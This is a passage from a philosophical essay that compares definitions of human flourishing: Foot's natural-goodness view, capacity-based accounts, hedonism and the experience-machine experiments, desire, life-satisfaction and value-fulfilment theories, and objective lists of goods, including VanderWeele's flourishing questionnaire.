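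Woodcock had pressed this point in an earlier paper as a dilemma, which Jordan summarizes as saying that Foot's account either has morally objectionable results or appeals to a standard that does not come from natural norms. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard is not grounded in what is empirically typical of human beings but denies that this is a weakness. Hlobil and Nieswandt defend Foot on a different point in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*. They argue that she never posits an obligation to be a good human being from which other obligations follow, so critics who ask where that obligation comes from have misread her. They may well be right, but we still need to know which facts about human beings count in order to say what flourishing consists in. Levy (2009) allows that natural goodness may be some sort of goodness but doubts that it supports the traditional virtues.

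### Who describes the species?

Several of Foot's defenders openly say that values enter at the start. On their view, as Woodcock reports it, we can't describe the human form of life from observation alone. Seeing observations as the life of one kind of creature requires interpretation, and in our own case we interpret them with values we already hold and then revise. Observation still matters, and two of these defenders, Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, point out that nobody learns about bobcats without observing them.

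Woodcock argues that this position is unstable. If statistics fix the norm, the first early human with a markedly greater capacity for sympathy than the rest was defective, although later humans with the same capacity are not. Defenders can avoid this verdict by saying that the norm was never merely statistical and that we can revise our description of the species. Woodcock responds with Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, who believes that he is turning into a higher being and is no longer a man. If describing a form of life is partly up to those who live it, defenders must explain why his description is wrong. They could easily point to his anatomy and genes, but Woodcock thinks they gave up the right to that answer when they told critics that biological data do not settle the norms. They could also say that the same norms bind every rational being, whatever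 its species, but that is Immanuel Kant's theory, and it makes human nature irrelevant.

The Dolarhyde case seems weaker than Woodcock suggests. A defender can use biology to determine who is human and interpretation to determine what a good human life is like, and one deluded man cannot settle that interpretation alone. But the difficulty then lies in the interpretation. Two sane, well-informed people may describe human life differently because one values ambition and the other values peace of mind, and more fieldwork will not always show which of them is right.

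### More than one way of being human

People have lived as herders, nuns, traders and sailors, and a list of what "the human being" does seems bound to favour some of these lives over others. Jack Griffiths (2018), in *Re-thinking ‘Flourishing’ as an Organic Concept of the Good*, began as an admirer of Foot but lost confidence in her idea of a still picture taken from the film of evolution. He thinks such a picture would show only variation. Living things develop differently in different surroundings and help shape their own development, so nature limits the lives they can lead but doesn't prescribe a proper form within those limits. He proposes that to flourish is to create one's own way of living rather than to fulfil a form given in advance. He also fears that any image of the properly human will mark some people as malformed.

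Foot's side can answer part of this by describing human life more generally. Human beings speak some language, bring up children in some kind of household, and mourn their dead in some way. Norms this general leave room for the nun and the sailor. Naturalists can also accept that human nature changes. *Changing Our Nature* (2023) argues that Foot's notion of a life form does not depend on an ahistorical picture of human beings, and that people sometimes change the conditions of their flourishing when they find new words for them.

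However, we cannot tell from a general description like "Human beings need company" whether a hermit with two visitors a year is missing something. The more ways of life a norm permits, the fewer disputes it can settle, and the lives people argue about tend to be among those it permits. Jack Griffiths's alternative has a similar problem, because people can be creative in ruining their lives.

### Capacities and their development

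Richard Kraut relies less on what the species does and more on how a person grows. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he argues that people flourish when they develop their cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical powers and enjoy using them. Nassar, in *Concept Note*, quotes a formulation in which people who flourish develop "properly and fully" the capacities they naturally have early in life, given favourable conditions. A child who learns to talk, run, make friends and control her temper is flourishing, and we can say so without asking her opinion.

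Nassar also reports three objections by the philosopher Steven Cahn: nobody can realise all of his potential in one lifetime, nobody can know early on what his potential is, and it is unclear who could decide such things for someone else. The first objection is correct if "fully" means every talent, since a girl who might have become either a concert pianist or an Olympic rower will have to neglect one of the two. It has much less force if Kraut means broad powers, because she can develop her mind, body and affections through either career. The other two concern how we find out whether someone flourishes and who has authority over her. They matter for schools, but a definition can be correct even if it is hard to apply.

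The word "properly" raises a different difficulty. Young children also have natural capacities for spite, deceit and domination, and with practice they can become very good at them. Kraut has to either leave these capacities out of his account or say that people develop them properly by learning to restrain them. Either way, he needs a reason for treating friendliness differently from spite, and naturalness can't be the reason because both are natural.

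The most detailed recent definition in this tradition comes from Kristján Kristjánsson, who writes on the aims of education. In 2020 he defined flourishing as the activity of living a meaningful life, one that has a purpose in the person's own eyes and is also objectively valuable. On his definition, the person chooses this activity freely, carries it on without too many hindrances and develops it over time. In doing so, she satisfactorily realises her natural capacities in the tasks specific to human life at which people, as rational, social, moral and emotional agents, can most excel.

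Much of Kristjánsson's definition is informative. It excludes a slave's life, which is not freely chosen, and a life of drifting, which lacks purpose. But several of its words are evaluative, and it does not explain them fully. It explains "meaningful" partly as "objectively valuable" without saying which lives are valuable. "Satisfactorily" implies a standard that the definition does not state. "Excel" has to be limited to tasks at which success is admirable, because human beings also excel beyond any other species at organised warfare. None of these words means the same as "flourishing", so the definition is not plainly circular, as "flourishing is when life is good" is. However, it depends on value judgements that the phrase "natural capacities" cannot supply.

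### Infancy, old age and illness

The theologian Paul Griffiths objects in The Lamp's *Against Human Flourishing* that if people flourish by exercising mature human capacities, most of a life may seem to be preparation or decline. He compares flourishing to the *floruit* in a biographical dictionary, the few decades in which a person did the work she is known for. Wordsworth wrote no poems as a baby and, arguably, only bad ones as an old man. Griffiths says that if we think of human life this way, we care for babies because of what they will become and for the old because of what they used to be, and we can love the sick "as they now are but not for what they now are".

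Thompson's logic deals well with infancy and old age. Natural-historical judgements cover a whole life cycle, the caterpillar as well as the butterfly. A baby who cannot talk lacks nothing that belongs to a human being of that age, and a woman of eighty who no longer runs may be just as a woman of eighty should be. Griffiths also says that advocates of flourishing can see death only as a failure, and that their ideal must be to postpone it for ever. This may be true of people who only want more years of peak performance. A follower of Foot has more reason than most to disagree, since human beings are mortal by nature.

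Illness is a harder case. On Foot's theory, a man who has lost his speech to a stroke has a natural defect. Griffiths agrees that such losses are real and that we are right to lament them, but he thinks they are more than losses, because damage and good are often hard to separate. He thinks that the urgency with which people study and the late style of some artists depend on their knowing that they will die. A naturalist could answer that the loss is a cause of these goods and not a part of them, as a pension is a cause of the retired teacher's good life. That answer works for slavery, another of Griffiths's cases, where he finds good in the resistance and none in owning people. It is less convincing for mortality, because it is hard to say what human love or ambition would be like if nobody died.

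Griffiths also argues that membership of a species settles much less about a person than about a rhododendron, which mainly has to bloom. A person can take on very many roles, and we can't tell from biology which of them will repair a life and which will damage it. Unlike some of his case, this part does not depend on Catholic doctrine, and an atheist such as Foot could accept it. She would add that biology still rules out some roles. For example, no infant can do well as a recluse.

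### Defining flourishing or choosing the facts

The account passes the four tests fairly well for plants and most animals. A wolf flourishes if it develops, feeds itself, reproduces and takes its place in the pack as wolves do, and we can tell whether it does without knowing what is valuable in general. If we applied this definition unchanged to human beings, it would still avoid circularity, and it would exclude some lives that people admire, including the celibate scholar's. But it would fail the fourth test, because few people on reflection think that a contented scholar without children has failed to flourish, or that infanticide doesn't count against a mother's life as long as her other children thrive.

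Foot, Hursthouse, Kraut and Kristjánsson all avoid such verdicts by using a value word ("deprived", "rightly", "properly", "satisfactorily"). None of their definitions passes the strict reading of the first test, which forbids all evaluative language. They can pass the permissive reading if they do not go on to explain "deprived" as "lacking what a flourishing person has". The safest way to avoid that explanation is to name what the deprived person lacks, such as language, friendship, play or understanding. The named goods then supply most of the content, as VanderWeele's five domains did for his definition. Human nature explains why such goods are open to people and not to wolves, but not why the list includes these human possibilities and leaves out domination. In the human case, then, the account relies on a prior idea of the good to select its natural facts.

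Facts about human nature still count against some ideals, whatever values we start from. Children depend on adults for longer than almost any other young animals, and adults who get no company at all tend to deteriorate. A person who had never needed anybody could not have survived his first week, so nobody can meet the ideal of complete self-sufficiency. Such facts help the naturalist exclude lives that other people have praised, as the second test requires.

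The third test depends on details that nobody has fully worked out. Hursthouse does not say how to weigh the four ends against each other, and a firefighter who dies saving her neighbours serves the good functioning of her group but not her own survival. Hursthouse can consistently call the firefighter's courage a virtue, because she assesses traits by what they generally do. But without weights, the four ends do not determine whether the firefighter's life went well.

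Suppose a night watchman gave up music and most of his friends years ago. He misses neither, likes his work and would change nothing. On Kraut's view, he is flourishing less than he could because he has let important powers wither, however much he enjoys using the ones he has kept. Many people would hesitate to say so. The watchman could accept this account of human nature and still ask why the capacities of his species should determine how well his own life is going if he has no wish to use them.

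## Definitions from a person's own experience, desires or judgement

The night watchman who gave up music and most of his friends thinks that his life is going well, and many philosophers believe that whether he is right depends on something in his own mind. They hold that a thing can make a person better off only if she favours it, or would favour it under certain conditions, such as being rational or well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the resonance constraint. By this principle, if the watchman is indifferent to music and would stay indifferent under those conditions, music cannot make his life better, whatever it does for other humans.

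These theories are about well-being, so they define flourishing only if a flourishing life is the life best for the person living it. They differ in which of a person's attitudes matters and what the "certain conditions" are.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

According to hedonism, a life goes better for a person the more its pleasure exceeds its pain, and nothing else makes it better or worse in itself. Hedonists find it hard to see how anything could benefit someone except to the extent that she enjoys it, and it makes no difference to them whether she enjoys opera or darts. But they do tell people that pleasure itself is good for them, so on their view even an ascetic who despises pleasure is better off whenever she feels some.

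Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. If he was right, a long enough life as an oyster that feels only very faint pleasure would be better than eighty years as a fulfilled human being. John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of an oyster's pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. But if reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, something besides pleasantness seems to make a life good. A hedonist can say that nobility matters only because it makes the experience more pleasant, but then it is unclear why a long enough oyster life would not be as good.

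The best-known objection comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 described a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A woman floating in its tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would not have to stay outside to look after others, because they could plug in too. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, and rightly so, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists more than two dozen authors who treated the thought experiment as a decisive refutation of hedonism or similar theories.

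From 2010, experimenters asked why people refuse to enter the experience machine. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling students to imagine that their lives so far had been simulated and asking whether they wanted to unplug. Some were told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, others as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and whose best experiences had nearly all been on the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), one group of Americans recruited online considered a machine for themselves, and a second group considered the same machine while imagining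 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's case: plug in or stay in reality | 79 | 16% |
| Reversed: stay plugged in or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Reversed: stay plugged in or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine life far more enjoyable | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, with both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 10% |
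| A more enjoyable life on a machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 68% |

The Monaco result is the most puzzling, because half the students stayed in the machine. Those who cared mainly about reality should have left, and so should those who cared only about pleasure, since a rich artist's life promises plenty of it. De Brigard attributes such answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) also to an aversion to risk. But the students may also have been reluctant to lose everyone they knew, which is not obviously irrational.

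The size of the effect is also uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality when De Brigard reversed the choice, but that figure is from the prison version, where reality was dreadful. De Brigard never put Nozick's own case to his students, so we don't know how many would have refused it. In Weijers's experiments, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's. Only 12 of those points came from giving Boris a past in both places, while another 12 came from having participants choose for a stranger and 16 from removing other distractions.

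Rowland makes the more basic objection that most people may think reality matters to a good life but a great deal of extra pleasure matters more. Such people would choose the machine for Boris in Weijers's version even though they are not hedonists. When Rowland removed the extra pleasure, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality.

Participants could not call the two lives equally good, which is a serious mistake according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rowland answers that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly. The second point is weak, because someone who is 95% sure of hedonism has nothing to lose by choosing reality and might gain something, so even near-hedonists should all choose it. The written explanations are better evidence, because most participants said why reality mattered in itself.

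The experiments therefore weaken Nozick's argument without showing that hedonism is true. They suggest that the refusal he relied on had several causes, and that people will give up a good deal of reality for enough pleasure, especially once the people they love are no longer in it. But hedonists have to say that reality and real friends have no value in themselves, and a survey in which people give up some reality for a lot of pleasure does not support that.

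Hedonists can reply better by explaining the intuition away. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, whereas people who believe that friendship and achievement matter for their own sake commit to both more fully and enjoy them more. So we would probably hold this belief even if hedonism were true. That is a reason to trust the intuition less, but not to think it is false.

### Desire, information and adaptation

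On a desire theory, a life goes well for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants. The experience machine would not give a novelist what she wants, because she wants to write a novel, not to have the experience of writing one. The theory became popular with economists, who could observe people's choices but could not compare their pleasures. An economist who accepts it does not have to decide whether poetry is better than football. However, a minority of people do want to plug into the machine, and the theory implies that it would be good for them.

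Philosophers have revised the desire theory several times. An angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. His strongest desire at that moment is plainly a poor guide to what would be good for him, so we should count desires over a whole life. But then it would be good to take Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and always available, so a lifelong addict would satisfy thousands of extra desires. To avoid this, the theorist can give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

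The case of an orphan raised in a monastery is a problem for that version too. He can stay a monk or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other lives are like. He might well be happier as a gardener. So the theorist revises the definition to say that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants and would still want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts.

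As it stands, this version does little to explain why gardening would be good for the monk. He doesn't want to garden, so gardening would satisfy no desire of his, even if he would want to do it after learning more. If we say that it would benefit him anyway because his better-informed self would want it, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory becomes an objective list, and informed desires are only evidence of what belongs on it. A desire theorist can still say that the monk would come to want the new life once he was living it. That is plausible for a gardener, but people can come to want almost anything, including Parfit's drug.

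Requiring desires to be informed also doesn't exclude a case that John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The informed-desire theory therefore implies that counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept this, provided that she isn't suffering from a neurosis. The proviso is compatible with the theory if it excludes only people whose compulsion frustrates their other desires. If it also excludes a calm and cheerful grass-counter, the theorist has to say what is wrong with her, and the natural answer is that counting grass is not worth a lifetime. That answer is a judgement about value, which a non-evaluative definition was supposed to avoid.

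Adaptive preferences are harder to dismiss than the grass-counter, who is imaginary. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both argued that people who live with severe deprivation often learn to want only what they can get. A girl whose family never considered sending her to school may grow up not wanting an education, and on a simple desire theory she then loses nothing by not having one. Telling her what schools teach may not make her want one, because her upbringing has shaped what she cares about as well as what she knows.

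The obvious repair is to ignore desires that people formed by adapting to bad circumstances, but adaptation is often sensible. A climber who loses a leg and takes up chess has also learned to want what he can get, and few people would say that his enthusiasm for chess doesn't count. To treat the two cases differently, we need to know which circumstances disqualify a desire. If the disqualifying circumstances are those that are bad for people, the account is circular, because it uses what is bad for people to explain what is good for them. If they are the unjust ones, the account isn't circular, but it depends on a theory of justice that the girl may not share.

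Desire theorists may also have the order of explanation wrong. Aristotle wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". The retired teacher wants to see her friends because she thinks friendship is worth having, and it would be strange for her to think it worth having because she wants it. The objection is less convincing for simple tastes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee need not believe tea is better, and getting tea still seems good for her.

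### Satisfaction with one's life

On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she is satisfied with it as a whole. This seems to leave even less to outsiders' judgement than adding up her desires does, since she decides how much her work matters compared with her marriage.

The difference from a desire theory may be smaller than it looks. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that these theories are desire theories about one's life as a whole, and that they are the only truly subjective accounts of well-being. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a standard questionnaire, gives the first claim some support, because one of its five items is "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life". The second claim makes sense if "subjective" means that the person's own verdict decides. The example of the ascetic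 shows that hedonism is not subjective in that sense.

The problem is that a person can be satisfied with very little. Suppose that a domestic servant has worked fourteen hours a day since childhood, may not leave the house alone, and tells an interviewer that she is content. The theory implies that her life is going well, and better than that of a restless surgeon who expected more. One reply is that outsiders underrate such lives, and sometimes they do. The servant may have a faith or a friendship that the interviewer knows nothing about. But this reply appeals to other good things in her life, whereas the theory implies that her contentment would be enough without them.

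L. W. Sumner therefore requires satisfaction to be informed and autonomous, so a contented person's judgement counts only if she understands her situation and judges it by her own standards. The second condition is the difficult one, because everybody gets their standards from somewhere, and a loving education shapes a child as thoroughly as an oppressive one. We might say that a person's standards are her own if she would keep them after learning how she acquired them. That test uses no value words, but the servant might pass it, since people are often loyal to the upbringing that limited them. If we then insist that nobody could autonomously accept such a life, we are judging the life rather than the way she thinks about it.

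### Fulfilling one's values or one's nature

Valerie Tiberius, an American philosopher, tries to keep the person's own point of view while leaving more room for mistakes. On her theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil their values over the long term. To value something, such as a friendship or a craft, is to want it, respond to it emotionally and judge that it gives one reasons to plan one's life around it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* explains that she keeps her theory subjective because she thinks nothing can benefit a person unless they can regard it as a benefit to themselves.

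Tiberius adds that the values must be appropriate, which means that they suit the person's desires and emotions, that she endorses them on reflection, and that she can fulfil them together over time. A man obsessed with fame may fail this condition because the obsession is ruining his marriage and his health, which he also values. This criticism relies on his own values and does not require the claim that fame is worthless. The grass-counter and the contented slave may fail the condition for similar reasons, but Tiberius concedes, consistently with her theory, that under certain conditions their lives could go well for them. People who are sure that a slave's life goes badly, however well her values fit together, will therefore need a different theory.

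The reviewer finds the word "appropriate" ambiguous. An ascetic might wholeheartedly approve of self-denial and practise it successfully despite constant emotional resistance. Her life is going well if feelings matter only as evidence of what she values or as obstacles to achieving it, but not if her values have to suit her feelings in order to count. Severe depression raises a related problem, because a depressed man may value nothing at all. Tiberius says that his life goes badly, but it cannot go badly by his own values if he has none. The reviewer suggests that it goes badly because he has an emotional need to care about something, which he has whether or not he values meeting it.

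In a more recent version, Jason Raibley and Tiberius say that it is good for people to have values they hold without inner conflict and to realise them through their own agency. In the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026), Raibley says that if hedonism or preference-satisfaction were true, spending money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday could all be equally good for someone, and that current measures of well-being suggest they are not. A hedonist can reply that gamblers end up with less pleasure. The agency condition is more useful, because it explains what a person on Nozick's machine is missing. But it also makes the theory rely less on that person's own judgement, since she believes that she is realising her values and is content with the result.

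Daniel Haybron starts from emotion instead, and defines happiness as a favourable emotional response to one's life. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* describes this as a "psychic affirmation" of one's life. Someone who has been brainwashed or is on the experience machine can also respond this way, so Haybron gives special weight to authentic happiness, which fulfils the person's own emotional nature. He holds that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she fulfils her individual nature, and that authentic happiness is a large part of this.

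In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, Haybron calls his account eudaimonistic rather than subjectivist, which puts him closer to Aristotle than to Bentham. Unlike the previous section's theories, his account takes its standard from the individual's nature rather than the nature of her species. If the watchman is solitary by temperament, he may be flourishing on Haybron's view, but on Kraut's he has let important powers wither. If he has merely grown numb, he is not flourishing on either view, even though he sincerely says that he would change nothing.

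### Whether the repaired accounts are still subjective

All the repaired accounts are still subjective in the sense that they depend on facts about the individual's mind, so two people with different temperaments can have different goods. But a person's actual opinion no longer settles what is good for her. An outsider can tell the servant that her contentment is not autonomous, or the watchman that his is not authentic, and may be right. This is a loss for people who chose this kind of theory so that nobody could tell them what is good for them.

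How much value a repair brings back into the definition depends on how we read its key word. "Informed" can be purely factual, and so can "autonomous" and "appropriate" if they mean only that a person's attitudes would survive certain discoveries or fit together. On those readings the definitions are not circular, but the grass-counter and some contented slaves can satisfy them. The definitions are certain to exclude these people only if "informed" includes seeing what is worth wanting and "autonomous" means free from influences that are bad for people. That reading of "autonomous" is plainly circular. The reading of "informed" is circular too, unless its defender can say what is worth wanting without mentioning the person's good.

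The theories do best on content in their original, unrepaired form. A hedonist can define a good life without any value words, so her definition passes even the strict reading of the first test, which no human-nature account did. It also passes the second, since it excludes the joyless surgeon and many saints and artists whom other people admire. Consistency is slightly harder to achieve. A woman may be satisfied with her whole life on Monday and dissatisfied on Tuesday, although nothing in it has changed, and a life-satisfaction theorist has to say which judgement counts.

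These definitions do worst on the fourth test. *Review of Badhwar Well being Happiness* (2016) reports that the philosopher Neera Badhwar finds untenable implications in all the main theories of this kind, including those of Sumner, Haybron and Tiberius. The verdict that a cheerful grass-counter's life is going well is easier to accept, because she may just be odd and the thought that she is wasting her life may be partly snobbery. It is much harder to believe that the servant's life is going well because she has stopped wanting to leave the house. Most people who reject that verdict think that freedom would make her life better whether or not she wants it, not that she is mistaken about her own desires.

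## Definitions by a list of goods

Anyone who thinks freedom would make the servant's life better, whether or not she wants it, already accepts one objective good. An objective list theory includes several. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. Because pleasure can be on the list, a list theorist can agree with the hedonist that the joyless surgeon's life lacks something, and also hold that a life on Nozick's machine does.

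The accounts based on human nature also ended up relying on particular goods. A list theorist starts with these goods and does not have to derive them from human nature.

### Goods that a person does not want

Lists of goods have trouble with the night watchman because of the same feature that helps them with the servant. If music is on the list, he is worse off without it, even though he doesn't miss it and would be bored at a concert. Critics call such theories elitist. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him.

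Part of the complaint confuses what is good for a person with what others may force on him. Even if music would be good for the watchman, that wouldn't entitle anyone to drag him to concerts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism. But if the watchman chooses to go to a concert and is unmoved by it, it is hard to see what he has gained.

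Hybrid accounts avoid this verdict because they also require the person to enjoy or desire the thing on the list. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reports that Derek Parfit raised the possibility of such an account, and that Robert Adams, Shelly Kagan and Susan Wolf defended versions of it. On a hybrid account, music does not benefit the watchman as long as it bores him. Counting grass does not benefit Rawls's mathematician either, however much she enjoys it, unless enjoyment is itself on the list.

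The servant's case is harder for a hybrid theorist to explain. She has no wish to leave the house, so the freedom to leave would not benefit her until she came to want or enjoy it. She probably would come to enjoy it, but that explains only why she would be better off later, not what is wrong with her life today. One could relax the account so that a thing benefits a person if it is either on the list or something she cares about. Freedom would then be good for the servant again, but counting grass would also be good for the mathematician.

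Fletcher tries to answer Railton's complaint without adding a separate condition. His list has six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He argues that each already includes some favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, for example, and achievement requires having aimed at what one achieves, so a person who was indifferent to everything would have none of these goods.

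This works only for goods of a certain kind. A person can be healthy, or know the capital of Mongolia, without caring about either, and neither health nor knowledge is on Fletcher's list. He suggests knowledge seems good for people only when it is an achievement or an exercise of virtue, so listing it separately would count the same good twice.

### Five lists compared

Other lists come from law, politics and psychology. The legal philosopher John Finnis named seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, the things people are really able to do or be in their circumstances. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go hungry, but only the one who fasts is able to eat. *Finding consensus on well-being in education* (Curren, Boniwell and colleagues, 2024) explains that Nussbaum treats her capabilities as human rights, whereas Amartya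 Sen leaves the list open for democratic debate.

The psychologist Carol Ryff drew on Aristotle when she divided well-being into six dimensions in 1989. Martin Seligman's PERMA (2011) takes its name from the initials of its five elements. The Harvard program's list comes from *On the promotion of human flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2017). The table puts entries that roughly correspond in the same row.

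| Good | Finnis | Nussbaum | Ryff | Seligman | VanderWeele (Harvard) | Number of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Sociability | Affiliation | Positive relations with others | Relationships | Close social relationships | 5 |
| Life and health | Life | Life; bodily health | – | – | Mental and physical health | 3 |
| Meaning | – | – | Purpose in life | Meaning | Meaning and purpose | 3 |
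| Directing one's own life | Practical reasonableness | Practical reason | Autonomy | – | – | 3 |
| Happiness | – | – | – | Positive emotion | Happiness and life satisfaction | 2 |
| Knowledge and the arts | Knowledge; aesthetic experience | Senses, imagination and thought | – | – | – | 2 |
| Play | Play | Play | – | – | – | 2 |
| Competence and success | – | – | Environmental mastery | Accomplishment | – | 2 |
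| Material security | – | Control over one's environment | – | – | Financial and material stability | 2 |
| Goods on one list only | Religion | Bodily integrity; emotions; other species | Personal growth; self-acceptance | Engagement | Character and virtue | 1 each |

Only relationships appear on all five lists, and the lists don't mean quite the same thing by them. Nussbaum's "affiliation" includes protection from discrimination and humiliation, while VanderWeele asks people whether they are content with their friendships. Grouping the goods differently would also change how many lists some of them appear on, since Finnis's practical reasonableness overlaps with what VanderWeele calls character.

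Some lists omit goods because of their intended use. VanderWeele suggests that psychologists may leave out health because they want to study how states of mind affect it. If a well-being score included health, it would predict health partly by definition. A later version of PERMA adds physical health, which VanderWeele thinks belongs in any overall assessment of flourishing.

### The Harvard questionnaire

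VanderWeele chose domains that people generally regard as ends in themselves and that nearly everyone desires. Requiring that nearly everyone desire a good makes agreement easier, but it is odd for an objective list, because it excludes any good that few people have learned to want. He argues that a person's own attitudes are not enough for flourishing, since someone could be satisfied with life and yet be utterly depraved or entirely dependent on narcotics.

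His questionnaire has twelve questions, two for each of six domains, and people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They rate their satisfaction with life, how happy they usually feel, and their physical and mental health. They say how worthwhile they find the things they do and whether they understand their purpose in life. They also say whether they are content with their friendships and relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would want. On money, they report how often they worry about normal monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing.

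VanderWeele took most of the questions from existing surveys but wrote the two on character himself, because he found almost no short general measures of virtue. One asks whether people always act to promote good, even when this is difficult, and he meant it to cover prudence and justice. The other asks whether they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. He meant it to cover courage and temperance, but a careful planner who lacks courage might still give himself a 10.

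The ten questions that are not about money give a score out of 100, which VanderWeele calls "Flourish". All twelve give "Secure Flourish", out of 120. He separates the scores because people do not generally regard financial security as an end in itself, but as something that helps the other goods last, as the retired teacher's pension lets her go on visiting her friends. He thinks Flourish better captures the concept of how someone is flourishing at a given time, but that Secure Flourish may be more useful in practice. If the teacher won the lottery, her Secure Flourish score might rise even if the other five domains stayed the same.

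The measure can also count a single good twice. VanderWeele notes that a question about life satisfaction lets people weigh the parts of their lives as they see fit. If the teacher's friends moved away, she would probably lower her ratings for both her relationships and her life as a whole.

The five domains don't make up the whole of flourishing either. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program claims only that any reasonable conception of flourishing would include them. Most religious people would add spiritual well-being, and many would consider it the most important part. The program notes that conceptions of spiritual well-being vary more between traditions, and it wants a list of what the traditions share.

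This caution is a problem if we want a definition, because Aristotle's condition of self-sufficiency requires a complete list. An incomplete list gives at most some of the things that flourishing requires. Even saying that flourishing requires them is a strong claim, since it implies that a chronically ill woman with close friends cannot fully flourish.

### Why these goods and not others

A list of goods alone doesn't explain why friendship is on it and fame is not. It also gives us no way to decide about something nobody has listed, such as solitude. The philosopher Roger Crisp distinguishes enumerative theories, which specify what is good for people, from explanatory theories, which specify what makes it good. Fletcher illustrates the difference with the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. A desire theory is explanatory,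 and we can use it to work out what is good for a stranger by finding out what she wants.

A list theorist could explain her list by saying that the goods on it perfect human nature, but then she has to explain why friendliness perfects it and domination does not. Or she might say only that each good advances well-being in its own way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows this answer, but it would be circular as an account of what well-being is.

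Fletcher denies that the list needs further explanation. A hedonist can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, nor can a desire theorist about why getting what one wants is, because "all explanation stops somewhere". Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, agrees that none of the three main theories offers an explanation of why the property it appeals to makes things good, but he thinks the fulfilment of our nature can explain it.

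Fletcher is right that a list is not defective just because we cannot explain its items. But he asks us to accept six unexplained claims, while a hedonist asks us to accept only one. How much this matters depends on how sure we are of the six. Most people are more sure that friendship is good for them than they are of any theory about why. The desire theorist's explanation also has a drawback, as we saw with Scanlon's example of the distant star.

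The choice of items does not have to be arbitrary. Fletcher suggests imagining two people with exactly the same goods, then giving one of them something extra. If that person now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list. We can also test an item already on the list by giving one of them more of it. If the two still seem equally well off, the item may not belong there.

We can apply this test to health. Suppose two women have the same friends, pleasures and achievements and will live equally long, but one has an irregular heartbeat that never causes symptoms. It is hard to believe her life is worse, which suggests that much of the value of health comes from what it makes possible. VanderWeele, who treats health as an end in itself, could reply that a harmless irregularity isn't ill health. Fletcher does not think his tests are conclusive, partly because people may confuse a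 thing's usual effects with its value.

The American philosopher Michael Bishop offers another reason for grouping these goods together. In *The Good Life* (2015), he proposes that well-being is a self-sustaining causal network of positive feelings, attitudes, traits and accomplishments. The teacher's friends cheer her up, her cheerfulness makes her good company, and being good company helps her keep her friends. On this view, friendship and cheerfulness belong together because they are parts of the same process, and the stronger that process is, the better her life goes. The causal claim has some support. Curren and colleagues, citing Bishop, say that research points to many connections between the aspects of well-being, and VanderWeele expects each of his domains to affect the others.

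Bishop's proposal explains why people who have some of these goods tend to have others, but it does less to explain why they are good. A man may stay at home because he is depressed and become more depressed because he stays at home, which is also a self-sustaining network. Bishop excludes it because its parts are not positive. By "positive" he means, roughly, that they feel good, lead to good feelings or are valued by the person or her culture. So pleasure and people's values, rather than the causal structure, determine which networks are good.

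Some goods also do not sustain any others. A dying woman's reconciliation with her brother may make her last week much better, although it has no time to lead to anything else. Bishop can count it as a fragment of a network, but the reconciliation's value does not seem to depend on what it might have caused.

### General and specific lists

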